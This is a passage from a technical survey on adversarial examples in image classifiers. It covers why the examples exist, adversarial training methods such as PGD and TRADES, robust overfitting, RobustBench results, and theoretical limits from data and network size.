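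Gilmer and colleagues traced the source of the errors using a simpler network, whose decision boundary is the ellipsoid Σαᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the point after a rotation. The network classifies every point correctly if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1. Training with unlimited data put them all in this range. With a million examples, most fell outside it, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points, because the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel on a typical point. An attacker can move the point towards coordinates whose coefficients err in the same direction. Even when training started with perfect coefficients, the network soon had adversarial examples, while its average loss kept falling. Whether this network has any errors therefore depends on the training method and the amount of data, although geometry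 determines how near those errors are.

### When the classes fill the space

A second kind of theorem does not assume that the classifier makes mistakes on real data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises the idea: if a classifier divides a sphere, ball or cube into a few sizeable regions, most points lie close to a region with a different label.

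Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for images, which occupy a cube because each value lies between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class's images anywhere in the cube, where 1 means that they are spread evenly. A random image from the class is then either mislabelled or within ℓ2 distance ε of another label, with probability at least

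1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For U = 1, the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 gives 93%, and a radius of 1 gives 99.97%. Both radii are very small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is about 55.

However, the result depends heavily on U. If a class fills a cube with sides half as long, its density is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε exceeds 18, a third of the full cube's diagonal. The images of a real class are almost certainly packed much more tightly than that, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

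The guarantee also depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for U = 1, so it guarantees nothing. Even a tighter proof couldn't show that most images are vulnerable for every classifier. If a classifier divides the cube by whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5, an attacker who can move that pixel by 8/255 can change the label of only about 6% of images. A classifier that adds up thousands of pixels lacks this protection, as in the linear example.

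Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether more pixels make images harder to defend, as is commonly believed. If every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a b × b block of identical pixels, the number of dimensions grows by a factor of b². They proved that the best achievable robustness, measured in ℓ2, grows by a factor of exactly b, as does the ℓ2 norm of the image. Standard networks did become more fragile on the enlarged digits, but only because training failed to find the more robust classifiers that exist. They then compared digits of 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values and also ten classes. The photographs were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of photographs, which lowers U. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

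"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" concludes that its title question is "ill-posed". Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the norm used to measure perturbations and the maximum perturbation size allowed, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

### Whether real images are spread out this way

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to measure the concentration of image datasets directly, with an estimate that provably approaches the true value as the sample grows. Measuring concentration means finding, among all sets that hold a given share of the images, the one with the fewest other images nearby. A classifier would be most robust if its errors fell in that set, so the set gives an upper limit on robustness. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm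 Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searches for this set among half-spaces, each of which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

On MNIST, the geometry allows errors to lie much farther from the images than those of an ordinary convolutional network do. Gilmer and colleagues took a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most. It held 1% of the images, and the average distance to it was 6.59. The network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. The error rate alone therefore cannot explain why the network's errors were so close.

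However, the half-space is not the error set of any real classifier, and a classifier that tells digits apart may be unable to confine its mistakes to a half-space. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore also constrains the label uncertainty of the candidate set, which should bring the set closer to the mistakes classifiers actually make.

The most obvious objection to the claim that vulnerability is unavoidable is that perturbations that defeat a network rarely fool people. If photographs were as concentrated as points on a high-dimensional sphere, almost every picture would be close to one that a person gets wrong, even if people made mistakes only occasionally. Either photographs are less concentrated than that, or people have nearby errors that nobody has found. The second possibility is hard to exclude, because no one can compute gradients through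 a person's visual system to run a white-box attack. Even so, the objection puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that robust image classification is impossible.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, start from this objection and ask what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They prove that the data must be "concentrated", by which they mean that it occupies a tiny volume, nearly the opposite of the earlier meaning. An input is classified correctly under every attack of length ε only if it lies deeper than ε inside the region with its label, and in many dimensions almost none of a region's volume is that deep. Shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.9 leaves 73% of its volume in three dimensions, but only about one part in 10¹⁴⁰ in 3,072 dimensions. For a classifier to be robust on most of a class, most of that class must therefore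 lie within the small volume that remains.

Packing inputs into a small volume isn't sufficient for a robust classifier to exist, since two classes could occupy the same volume. But a robust classifier exists if each class has its own small region and few of its inputs come within 2ε of another class's region. Pal and colleagues give an example on the sphere. The first class's points are spread evenly over distances from 0 to 0.1 from a pole, and the second class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates them. An attacker with ε = 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class across the cut, and almost none of the second, since nearly all of it lies near the equator. The density of the first class has no upper limit, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing here.

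The two sets of theorems are compatible because robustness is impossible for evenly spread data but possible for data that is tightly packed and well separated. Pal and colleagues conclude that a defence should exploit the structure of the data, which is the basic argument for structured priors. However, their proof doesn't show how to find the robust classifier for photographs, or that training could reach it.

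### From noise to attacks

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applied the geometric argument to real networks by using photographs with random noise added to every pixel. Even if clean photographs occupy a tiny volume, these noisy ones do not, and their distribution around each clean image is known exactly.

Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single bell-curve variable, also with standard deviation σ. If the noise causes errors at rate μ, the distance to the boundary must be

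d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise has a length of about σ√n, which is 5.5 for CIFAR-10. An attacker who knows the right direction therefore needs a change about 24 times shorter than the noise.

Ford and colleagues compared this formula with several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

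In one of their ImageNet examples, adding noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda made the classifier label it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the boundary with that class is 0.246 away, reasonably close to the 0.189 at which an attack found it. But an attack that could produce any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so a good prediction for one class doesn't rule out a much closer boundary with another.

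For the noisy images themselves, Ford and colleagues relied on a theorem that at least half lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where μ is the fraction mislabelled. This holds whatever the shape of the error region, and a flat boundary is the best case. The five networks they tested were close to this limit. To keep the typical image with noise of σ = 0.1 at least 0.5 from an error, a network could mislabel no more than about three such images in ten million. Real networks mislabel far more. One that Ford and colleagues trained on noise with σ = 0.15 correctly labelled only 77.5% of noisy test images.

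The theorem doesn't apply to clean images, where resistance to attack can improve without better performance in noise. Adversarial training made an MNIST network more resistant to small perturbations of clean digits but no better in noise. On CIFAR-10, training with heavy noise improved resistance to attack somewhat, though less than adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen little benefit from training with noise, but their noise was no larger than the attack perturbation, and the formula suggests that the noise vector has to be dozens of times longer.

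A proposed defence can therefore be checked easily by measuring its errors in noise, which should usually fall if the defence moves errors away from the image. Ford and colleagues ran this check on several published defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, and found no improvement.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, shift attention from the data to the network. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images that it assigns to c with high confidence:

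{x in the cube : p(c | x) > 0.9}.

They hypothesise that this set fills so much of image space that every image is close to the manifold of every class. To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of class c, and stop once that probability passes 0.9. They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways.

The participation ratio is (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ², where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3,072 if the variation is equal in every direction of CIFAR-10's image space. The two-nearest-neighbours estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, this ratio exceeds a value r with probability r⁻ᵈ, so d can be estimated from the observed ratios. When d is large,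 the estimate is too low unless the number of samples is extremely large, so the values for networks are lower bounds.

| CIFAR-10 images, per class | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The gap also appears with larger images and a different kind of training. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, had participation ratios above 135,000 out of 150,528 at its normal resolution. The result was similar whether the caption was random letters or "a photo of a bedroom".

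To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues model the manifold as a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random image is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average, after squaring. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, and each of them adds that amount. In the other d directions the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that distance. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions.

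They then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds that were further from random images. They saw the same trends on ImageNet. In the most robust networks, samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional classes looked like horses, dogs or deer, while samples from standard networks looked like noise.

### Whether dimension is the cause

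The ellipsoid model can't explain vulnerability at the usual radius. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas a perturbation of 8/255 per value has a length of at most 1.74. The first term of the formula rises from 2 to 470 as the dimension falls from 3,060 to 250, and the dimension of natural images would only bring it to about 510. By this measure the most robust networks have already gained nearly all the available distance, yet one of them has only 71.07% robust accuracy.

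The word "dimension" is also a problem, because the perceptual manifold has the full 3,072 dimensions in every network, including the robust ones. A network's probabilities change continuously with the image, so if one image passes the 0.9 threshold, all sufficiently similar images do too. The two estimates describe how the samples spread out rather than the manifold's dimension, and that spread depends on how Salvatore and colleagues produced the samples.

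Their samples begin as noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, because of the finite sample, and the standard network's figure is almost identical. This suggests that a tiny change to the noise was enough to make the network confident. In a robust network, the search has to make large changes, which add similar patterns to many samples and lower the ratio. The dimension may therefore partly measure sensitivity to small changes, in which case robustness would lower the dimension, rather than a lower dimension causing robustness.

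The threshold also complicates the comparison. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident on test images, but robust networks are usually only 60–70% confident on those they classify correctly. A threshold of 0.9 therefore includes most ordinary photographs of a class for a standard network but excludes most of them for a robust one. Dividing all of a network's scores by a constant would lower its confidence but not its true robust accuracy. This would also shrink its perceptual manifold at 0.9 and could change the estimated dimension. Setting each network's threshold at its typical confidence on correctly classified photographs would make the comparison fairer.

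A network can also be robust without having a low dimension. One network in the study had 43.21% robust accuracy, although the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. None of the networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension, which Salvatore and colleagues suggest trying. If such training, done without adversarial examples, raised robust accuracy under a strong adaptive attack, that would be much better evidence that dimension affects robustness.

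## Adversarial training: the method and its results

Standard training does little to favour a robust classifier for photographs, even if one exists, because its loss never includes perturbed images. Adversarial training includes perturbed images in the loss, with their original labels.

### The objective and one training step

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on FGSM examples, but the usual formulation comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With weights θ and loss L, the aim is to find

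min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the average E runs over images x with labels y. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. When the cross-entropy loss is below log 2, the correct class has more than half the probability. So if the inner maximum for an image is below log 2, no allowed perturbation can change its label. Training only approximates that maximum, though, so a low training loss doesn't prove robustness.

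With the settings now common for CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images, typically 1,024 or 2,048, and add a random perturbation within ε = 8/255 to each.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run ten PGD steps of size 2/255 to raise the loss. Together the steps can cover 20/255, enough to cross the whole allowed range of 16/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and update the weights to reduce the loss.

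Step 3 treats the attacked images as fixed, although a change in the weights would also change the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, for which the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation. In practice, its conditions don't hold, because ReLU units have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Madry and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

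Step 2 takes most of the compute. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, the backward pass that yields the gradient for the weights takes about two, so an ordinary training step takes about three. An attack step takes about two, because it needs the gradient for the pixels but not for the weights. Ten attack steps and one weight update take about 23 units, nearly eight times as much as an ordinary step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the figure at nine times. Their training method also processes the clean images at each update, which would account for the difference.

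When Madry and colleagues trained networks at large perturbation radii with single-step FGSM, which takes less computation than PGD, the networks fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Some small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although standard training made the same architectures accurate. Robustness seems to require a more complicated decision boundary than standard accuracy does, and therefore a larger network.

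Their wide CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven attack steps, had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. This was a large improvement, because networks with standard training classify almost no images correctly under PGD at this radius. However, PGD still left more than half the images misclassified.

### TRADES

The min-max objective has no separate term for clean images, so a designer can't easily choose how much clean accuracy to give up. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced a loss called TRADES that makes this choice explicit.

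Their derivation starts with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a classifier that takes the sign of a score f(x). An attacker can succeed on an input in two ways. Either the classifier already mislabels x, or it labels x correctly but some x′ within ε falls on the other side of the decision boundary. No input belongs to both groups, so

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

Neither error rate has a useful gradient, because each input's contribution jumps between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace them with a decreasing function φ that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative, such as φ(a) = log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ). A clean error means that y·f(x) ≤ 0, so the average of φ(y·f(x)) is at least the clean error rate. A boundary error means that f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0 for some allowed x′, so the average of max φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ), with the maximum taken over allowed x′, is at least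 the boundary error rate for any positive λ. Training can minimise the sum of these two averages, which is an upper bound on the robust error.

For more than two classes, the loss becomes

cross-entropy(x, y) + β · max_δ D(p(x), p(x + δ)),

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, β = 1/λ sets the weight of the penalty, and D measures the difference between two such lists. In practice D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises any prediction that changes nearby, whether or not the prediction was right. Because the penalty doesn't involve the label, it can also use unlabelled images.

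The attack differs slightly from ordinary PGD. The penalty has its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so its gradient is also zero there. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount of random noise first, so that the attack has a nonzero gradient to follow.

Raising β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, β = 0.1 gave 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. At β = 1 the figures were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at β = 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, varying β over the same range barely affected clean accuracy. A larger network with β = 6 had 56.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.04% for the network of Madry and colleagues under the same attack.

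### Robust overfitting

Much of that improvement came from stopping training at the right time. With standard training, test accuracy usually holds steady or keeps rising long after a network has fitted its training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that with adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images can fall as training continues. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Madry and colleagues, reducing the size of the weight updates after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the network kept improving on attacked training images.

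They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

TRADES also loses robust accuracy when trained too long. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. The published TRADES result came from an earlier point in training, but the figure for the older method, PGD training, did not. With the same network design and attack, stopping PGD training early gave 57.7%, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. The apparent lead of TRADES therefore came mostly from stopping earlier, though it still offers a convenient way to set the balance between standard and robust accuracy.

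Using test images to choose when to stop training would inflate the result. Rice and colleagues therefore held back 1,000 training images to make that choice, and lost only 0.2 points compared with choosing on the test images. Larger networks reached higher peak robustness but still overfitted. Penalising large weights, masking parts of images and blending pairs of images did no better than early stopping.

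Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, suggest that after the peak a network loses features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish both cars and trucks from frogs. But a wheel detector also raises the truck score on a picture of a car, and the usual training label is 100% car. Once the loss is low, a network can lower it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have.

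To test this, they calculated how much each feature in the last hidden layer contributed to the correct class's score on attacked test images, then measured how much these contributions overlapped between classes. The overlap grew until the network was most robust, at training pass 108 of 200, and shrank as the network overfitted. In some images that only the later network misclassified, it used mainly a car's roof, whereas the earlier network used the whole car, including the wheels. Overlap and robustness fell together, but this doesn't establish that losing shared features makes a network less robust, since a network that memorises its training images might lose both.

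### Averaging weights and adding images

Weight averaging reduces the problem without requiring researchers to choose a single stopping point. During training, they keep a second copy of the weights, w̄, and after each update replace it with 0.995·w̄ + 0.005·w, where w is the current set. The copy reflects roughly the last 200 updates, so it changes more smoothly than w. Researchers then test the network using w̄.

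Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, continue training from the averaged weights. After each pass through the data, they mix the new weights with the previous ones, giving the previous ones more influence as training proceeds. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, this reduced both the early swings in robust accuracy and the later decline. Their theorem shows only that a mixture weighted heavily towards the previous weights makes predictions close to those of the previous network. Late in training, the method therefore works much like gradual early stopping.

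Adding training images addresses overfitting more directly, because a network can't memorise images it rarely sees twice. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier. Together with early stopping, this raised a small network's robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%. Nothing else they added clearly beat early stopping alone.

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic images. Trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, it can generate millions of synthetic images for adversarial training. These fill gaps between the photographs, where the classifier would otherwise have no examples to learn from. In most of Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments, the classifier trained on each synthetic image only once.

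### The CIFAR-10 record

RobustBench shows how much these changes have improved robustness at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. In the network names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is a width multiplier.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
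| 500,000 unlabelled photographs, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 100 million synthetic images, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million synthetic images, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The TRADES figure was measured at a radius of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, which makes the test slightly easier. Early stopping probably explains most of the TRADES network's nine-point lead over the first network. Rice and colleagues' own entry, an adversarially trained network twice as wide, scores 53.42%.

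The next gain, about 6.5 points, came from adding unlabelled photographs, since the network was smaller than the previous one. Rice and colleagues also measured about the same increase when they added this kind of data.

The rise to 66.10% comes from both more data and a larger network. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, the 2021 paper behind that result, also has an entry at 63.38% for the smaller WideResNet-28-10. This suggests that the generated images and other changes in training added nearly four points, and the larger network almost three. Another 2021 network had already reached 66.56%, but it was trained with real photographs from outside CIFAR-10.

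Better images seem to explain most of the next gain. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a newer diffusion model, with the same network design and half as many synthetic images. Its WideResNet-28-10, trained on 20 million images, reached 67.31%, higher than the much larger 2021 network.

Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record of 73.71% with six times as many images and a deeper network, guided by scaling laws that predict robustness from network size, data and image quality. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A narrower network trained on the same number of images reached 71.59%, so the larger size contributed about two of the three percentage points gained. The record network still ranked first on 2 April 2026, ahead of an entry that adds a filtering step to it.

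Extra depth seems to do little without additional images. A WideResNet-70-16 trained in 2020 on CIFAR-10 alone had 57.14% robust accuracy, compared with 56.82% for a WideResNet-34-20 from the same work. The second network is somewhat wider but has about half as many layers. Adding real photographs raised the deeper network to 65.87%. The best entry with neither outside photographs nor synthetic images has 58.09%. Most of the progress since 2019 therefore depends on more training images, even when a generator produces them from the original ones.

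Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy less than it used to. The 2018 network was 7.6 points below RobustBench's standard network on clean images, while the 2024 network is only 1.1 points below it. The comparison favours the 2024 network, because the standard network is smaller and was trained without synthetic images, but it suggests that much of the early trade-off came from too little data.

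### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, leaving 500 for each. As of 3 April 2026, the highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-100 on RobustBench at the same radius was 42.66%, from a network with 75.22% clean accuracy. That network comes from the 2023 work on better diffusion models and used 50 million synthetic images. An attacker can make it misclassify over two-fifths of the images it labels correctly when clean, compared with about a fifth for the best CIFAR-10 network.

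ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger images, and researchers usually test classifiers on it at half the radius, 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion weights on a dataset of more than a billion web images. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record.

Most web images have captions instead of class labels. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the network to match each image with its caption, using a text network with fixed weights, while the attack perturbed the image to break the match. To classify an ImageNet picture, the network compares it with a text description of each class.

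Full adversarial training at this scale would have required an enormous amount of computation, so they split it into two stages. The long first stage used images of 112 × 112 pixels and a single attack step. The much shorter second stage used 224 × 224 pixels and three steps. In a smaller trial, training at low resolution first cut the computation to about a quarter and lowered robust accuracy under PGD only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was 39.3%. Using two or three attack steps in the first stage instead of one made almost no difference.

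The network also beat earlier networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, as it was, by about 14 points on ℓ2 attacks and 13 points on ℓ1 attacks. This is some evidence that training at scale made it resistant to more than the kind of attack used in training.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Networks with a billion weights are too large for most users, so researchers have tried to transfer robustness to smaller ones. In adversarial distillation, a small "student" network trains on attacked images to match the class probabilities of a robust "teacher" instead of a single correct label. Wei and colleagues' account predicts that this should help, because a teacher that gives a car some probability of being a truck lets the student keep using features that both classes share, such as wheels. In their experiments, distillation largely prevented the student from losing shared features late in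 training.

But a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) compared two teachers across five distillation methods. Students of the 66.10% network from 2021 averaged 40.68% under AutoAttack, while students of a teacher with only 57.71% on RobustBench averaged 50.59%. Between its peak and the end of training, the students' robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.23 points with the stronger teacher and 0.53 points with the weaker one.

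Lee and Chung trace the difference to training images that the student can't learn robustly. For each of several network designs, they trained 60 networks, using six methods with ten random starts each, and evaluated each network at the point in training when it was most robust. All 60 networks of a small design, MobileNet-V2, misclassified the same 8,979 training images, compared with 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. The stronger teacher was very confident about such images, while the weaker one spread its probability over several classes. A student that can't detect the relevant features can match a confident answer only by memorising accidental details, which an attacker can then exploit. Nakkiran's network became fragile in a similar way when it had to fit wrong labels.

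Lee and Chung also tested this by replacing up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 subset with unlearnable ones. Overfitting grew worse under ordinary adversarial training and with the confident teacher, but the uncertain teacher's students stayed robust. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although it doesn't show why the images are hard to learn. Lee and Chung attribute the difficulty to limited network capacity, because larger networks fail on fewer images. But some of the 1,559 images that defeated every WideResNet-34-10 may have wrong or ambiguous labels, which a larger network would not fix.

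## Why adversarial training has not closed the gap

The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench still mislabels more than a quarter of test images under attack, despite years of larger networks and hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Researchers have offered four main explanations. Robust learning may need far more data and more weights than accurate learning does. The returns on data and computation may be shrinking too fast for scale to help. Some attacked images may no longer match their labels, so no classifier could get them right. Training against one kind of perturbation may give little protection against others and may lower accuracy on clean images.

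### How many examples robust learning needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) started from a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified almost all of its attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. They asked whether having too few training examples could cause such a gap, whatever the training method.

Their model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is y·θ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every value, where θ is an unknown pattern of d numbers with length √d. The noise can be heavy, up to a constant times d^(1/4). They proved three results, all up to constant factors:

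- One labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% clean error.
- About ε²√d examples are enough for at most 1% error under ℓ∞ attack, for radii ε up to 1/4.
- If θ is random and the noise is at its heaviest, any learning algorithm with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples does little better than guessing under attack.

To see the size of the effect, let d = 10,000, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and take σ = 6 and ε = 0.5. A simple classifier multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average as its weights. A direct calculation gives these accuracies:

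| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 20% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

With one training example, each weight combines a signal of size 1 with noise of size 6, and 43% of the weights have the wrong sign. These errors mostly cancel on an ordinary input, but an attacker gains from the size of every weight, as in the linear example, and most of that size is noise. Averaging 20 training examples reduces the noise in each weight from 6 to about 1.3.

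The lower bound covers every algorithm because it is based on how much information the examples contain about θ. The best estimate of θ from a few noisy examples has small entries. If none of them exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from an input, and no algorithm given only those examples can then tell the two classes apart.

The result depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input value is either +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. One example again gives high clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. Schmidt and colleagues tested this on real images by adding a thresholding layer to their networks. On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black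 or white, the networks needed far fewer examples to become robust. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference. A structured prior can therefore replace a lot of training data, provided it is true of the signal.

They also trained networks on subsets of three image collections. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. This result and the later gains from synthetic images are good evidence that a shortage of data accounts for part of the gap. The theorem can't be used to estimate how large that part is, because it assumes data drawn from two Gaussian distributions, and photographs don't fit that assumption.

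### How many weights a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar result about the size of a network. Suppose it has p weights and must fit n training examples of d values each, scaled so that a typical input has length about 1. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The network's output changes smoothly with its weights, and the weights are not enormous.
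- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely strays much more than L/√d from its average.
- The labels contain noise, with average variance σ² for a given input.

With high probability, every such network whose mean squared training error is at least τ below σ² then has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

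L ≥ (τ/σ) · √(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithms. An error below σ² means that the network has memorised some of the noise.

The proof is easiest to follow with random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over almost all inputs, so it can't be close to +1 on many of them and close to −1 on many others. The chance that one fixed function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L². Fitting the examples with L near 1 therefore takes about nd weights, compared with about n when L is unconstrained.

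For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. If τ/σ and the unknown constant are both 1, a network with 50,000 weights has a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. This lower bound falls to about 2 for a WideResNet-28-10, which has 36 million weights, and to about 0.8 for a WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million. A bound of 0.8 is no real obstacle to robustness. The law may help to explain why small networks can't be robust, but it probably doesn't explain why the largest CIFAR-10 networks still fail. Those networks also train on most synthetic images only once or twice, so they have little opportunity to memorise noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping could avoid the law's conclusion.

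For ImageNet they estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion weights, while the largest robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion. They call this comparison "highly speculative". It depends on a guess about the effective dimension of photographs, which is probably far below the number of pixel values. The law also concerns training error and ℓ2 distance, while benchmarks measure test accuracy, usually under ℓ∞. Wang and colleagues' billion-weight network has since reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, so a network smaller than the estimate can still be fairly robust.

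Later work has loosened the assumptions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers networks with several outputs and training examples that depend on one another. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the concentration assumption, but this can make the guarantee very weak. According to the summary in *Does Order Matter* (2026), one of the lower bounds on L for general bounded data is of order n^(1/d), which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10. The strength of the original law therefore comes from assuming that images are spread out in a way nobody has verified.

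### What scaling can still buy

Theorems of this kind show that more data and weights may be necessary. To estimate how much they would help, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generator settings, with Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) from 1.65 to 35.54. FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and is zero when they match perfectly.

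They then fitted a formula for the test loss, a TRADES loss that combines clean and attacked images:

L(N, D, FID) = A/N^α + B·(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E·(1 + FID)^κ.

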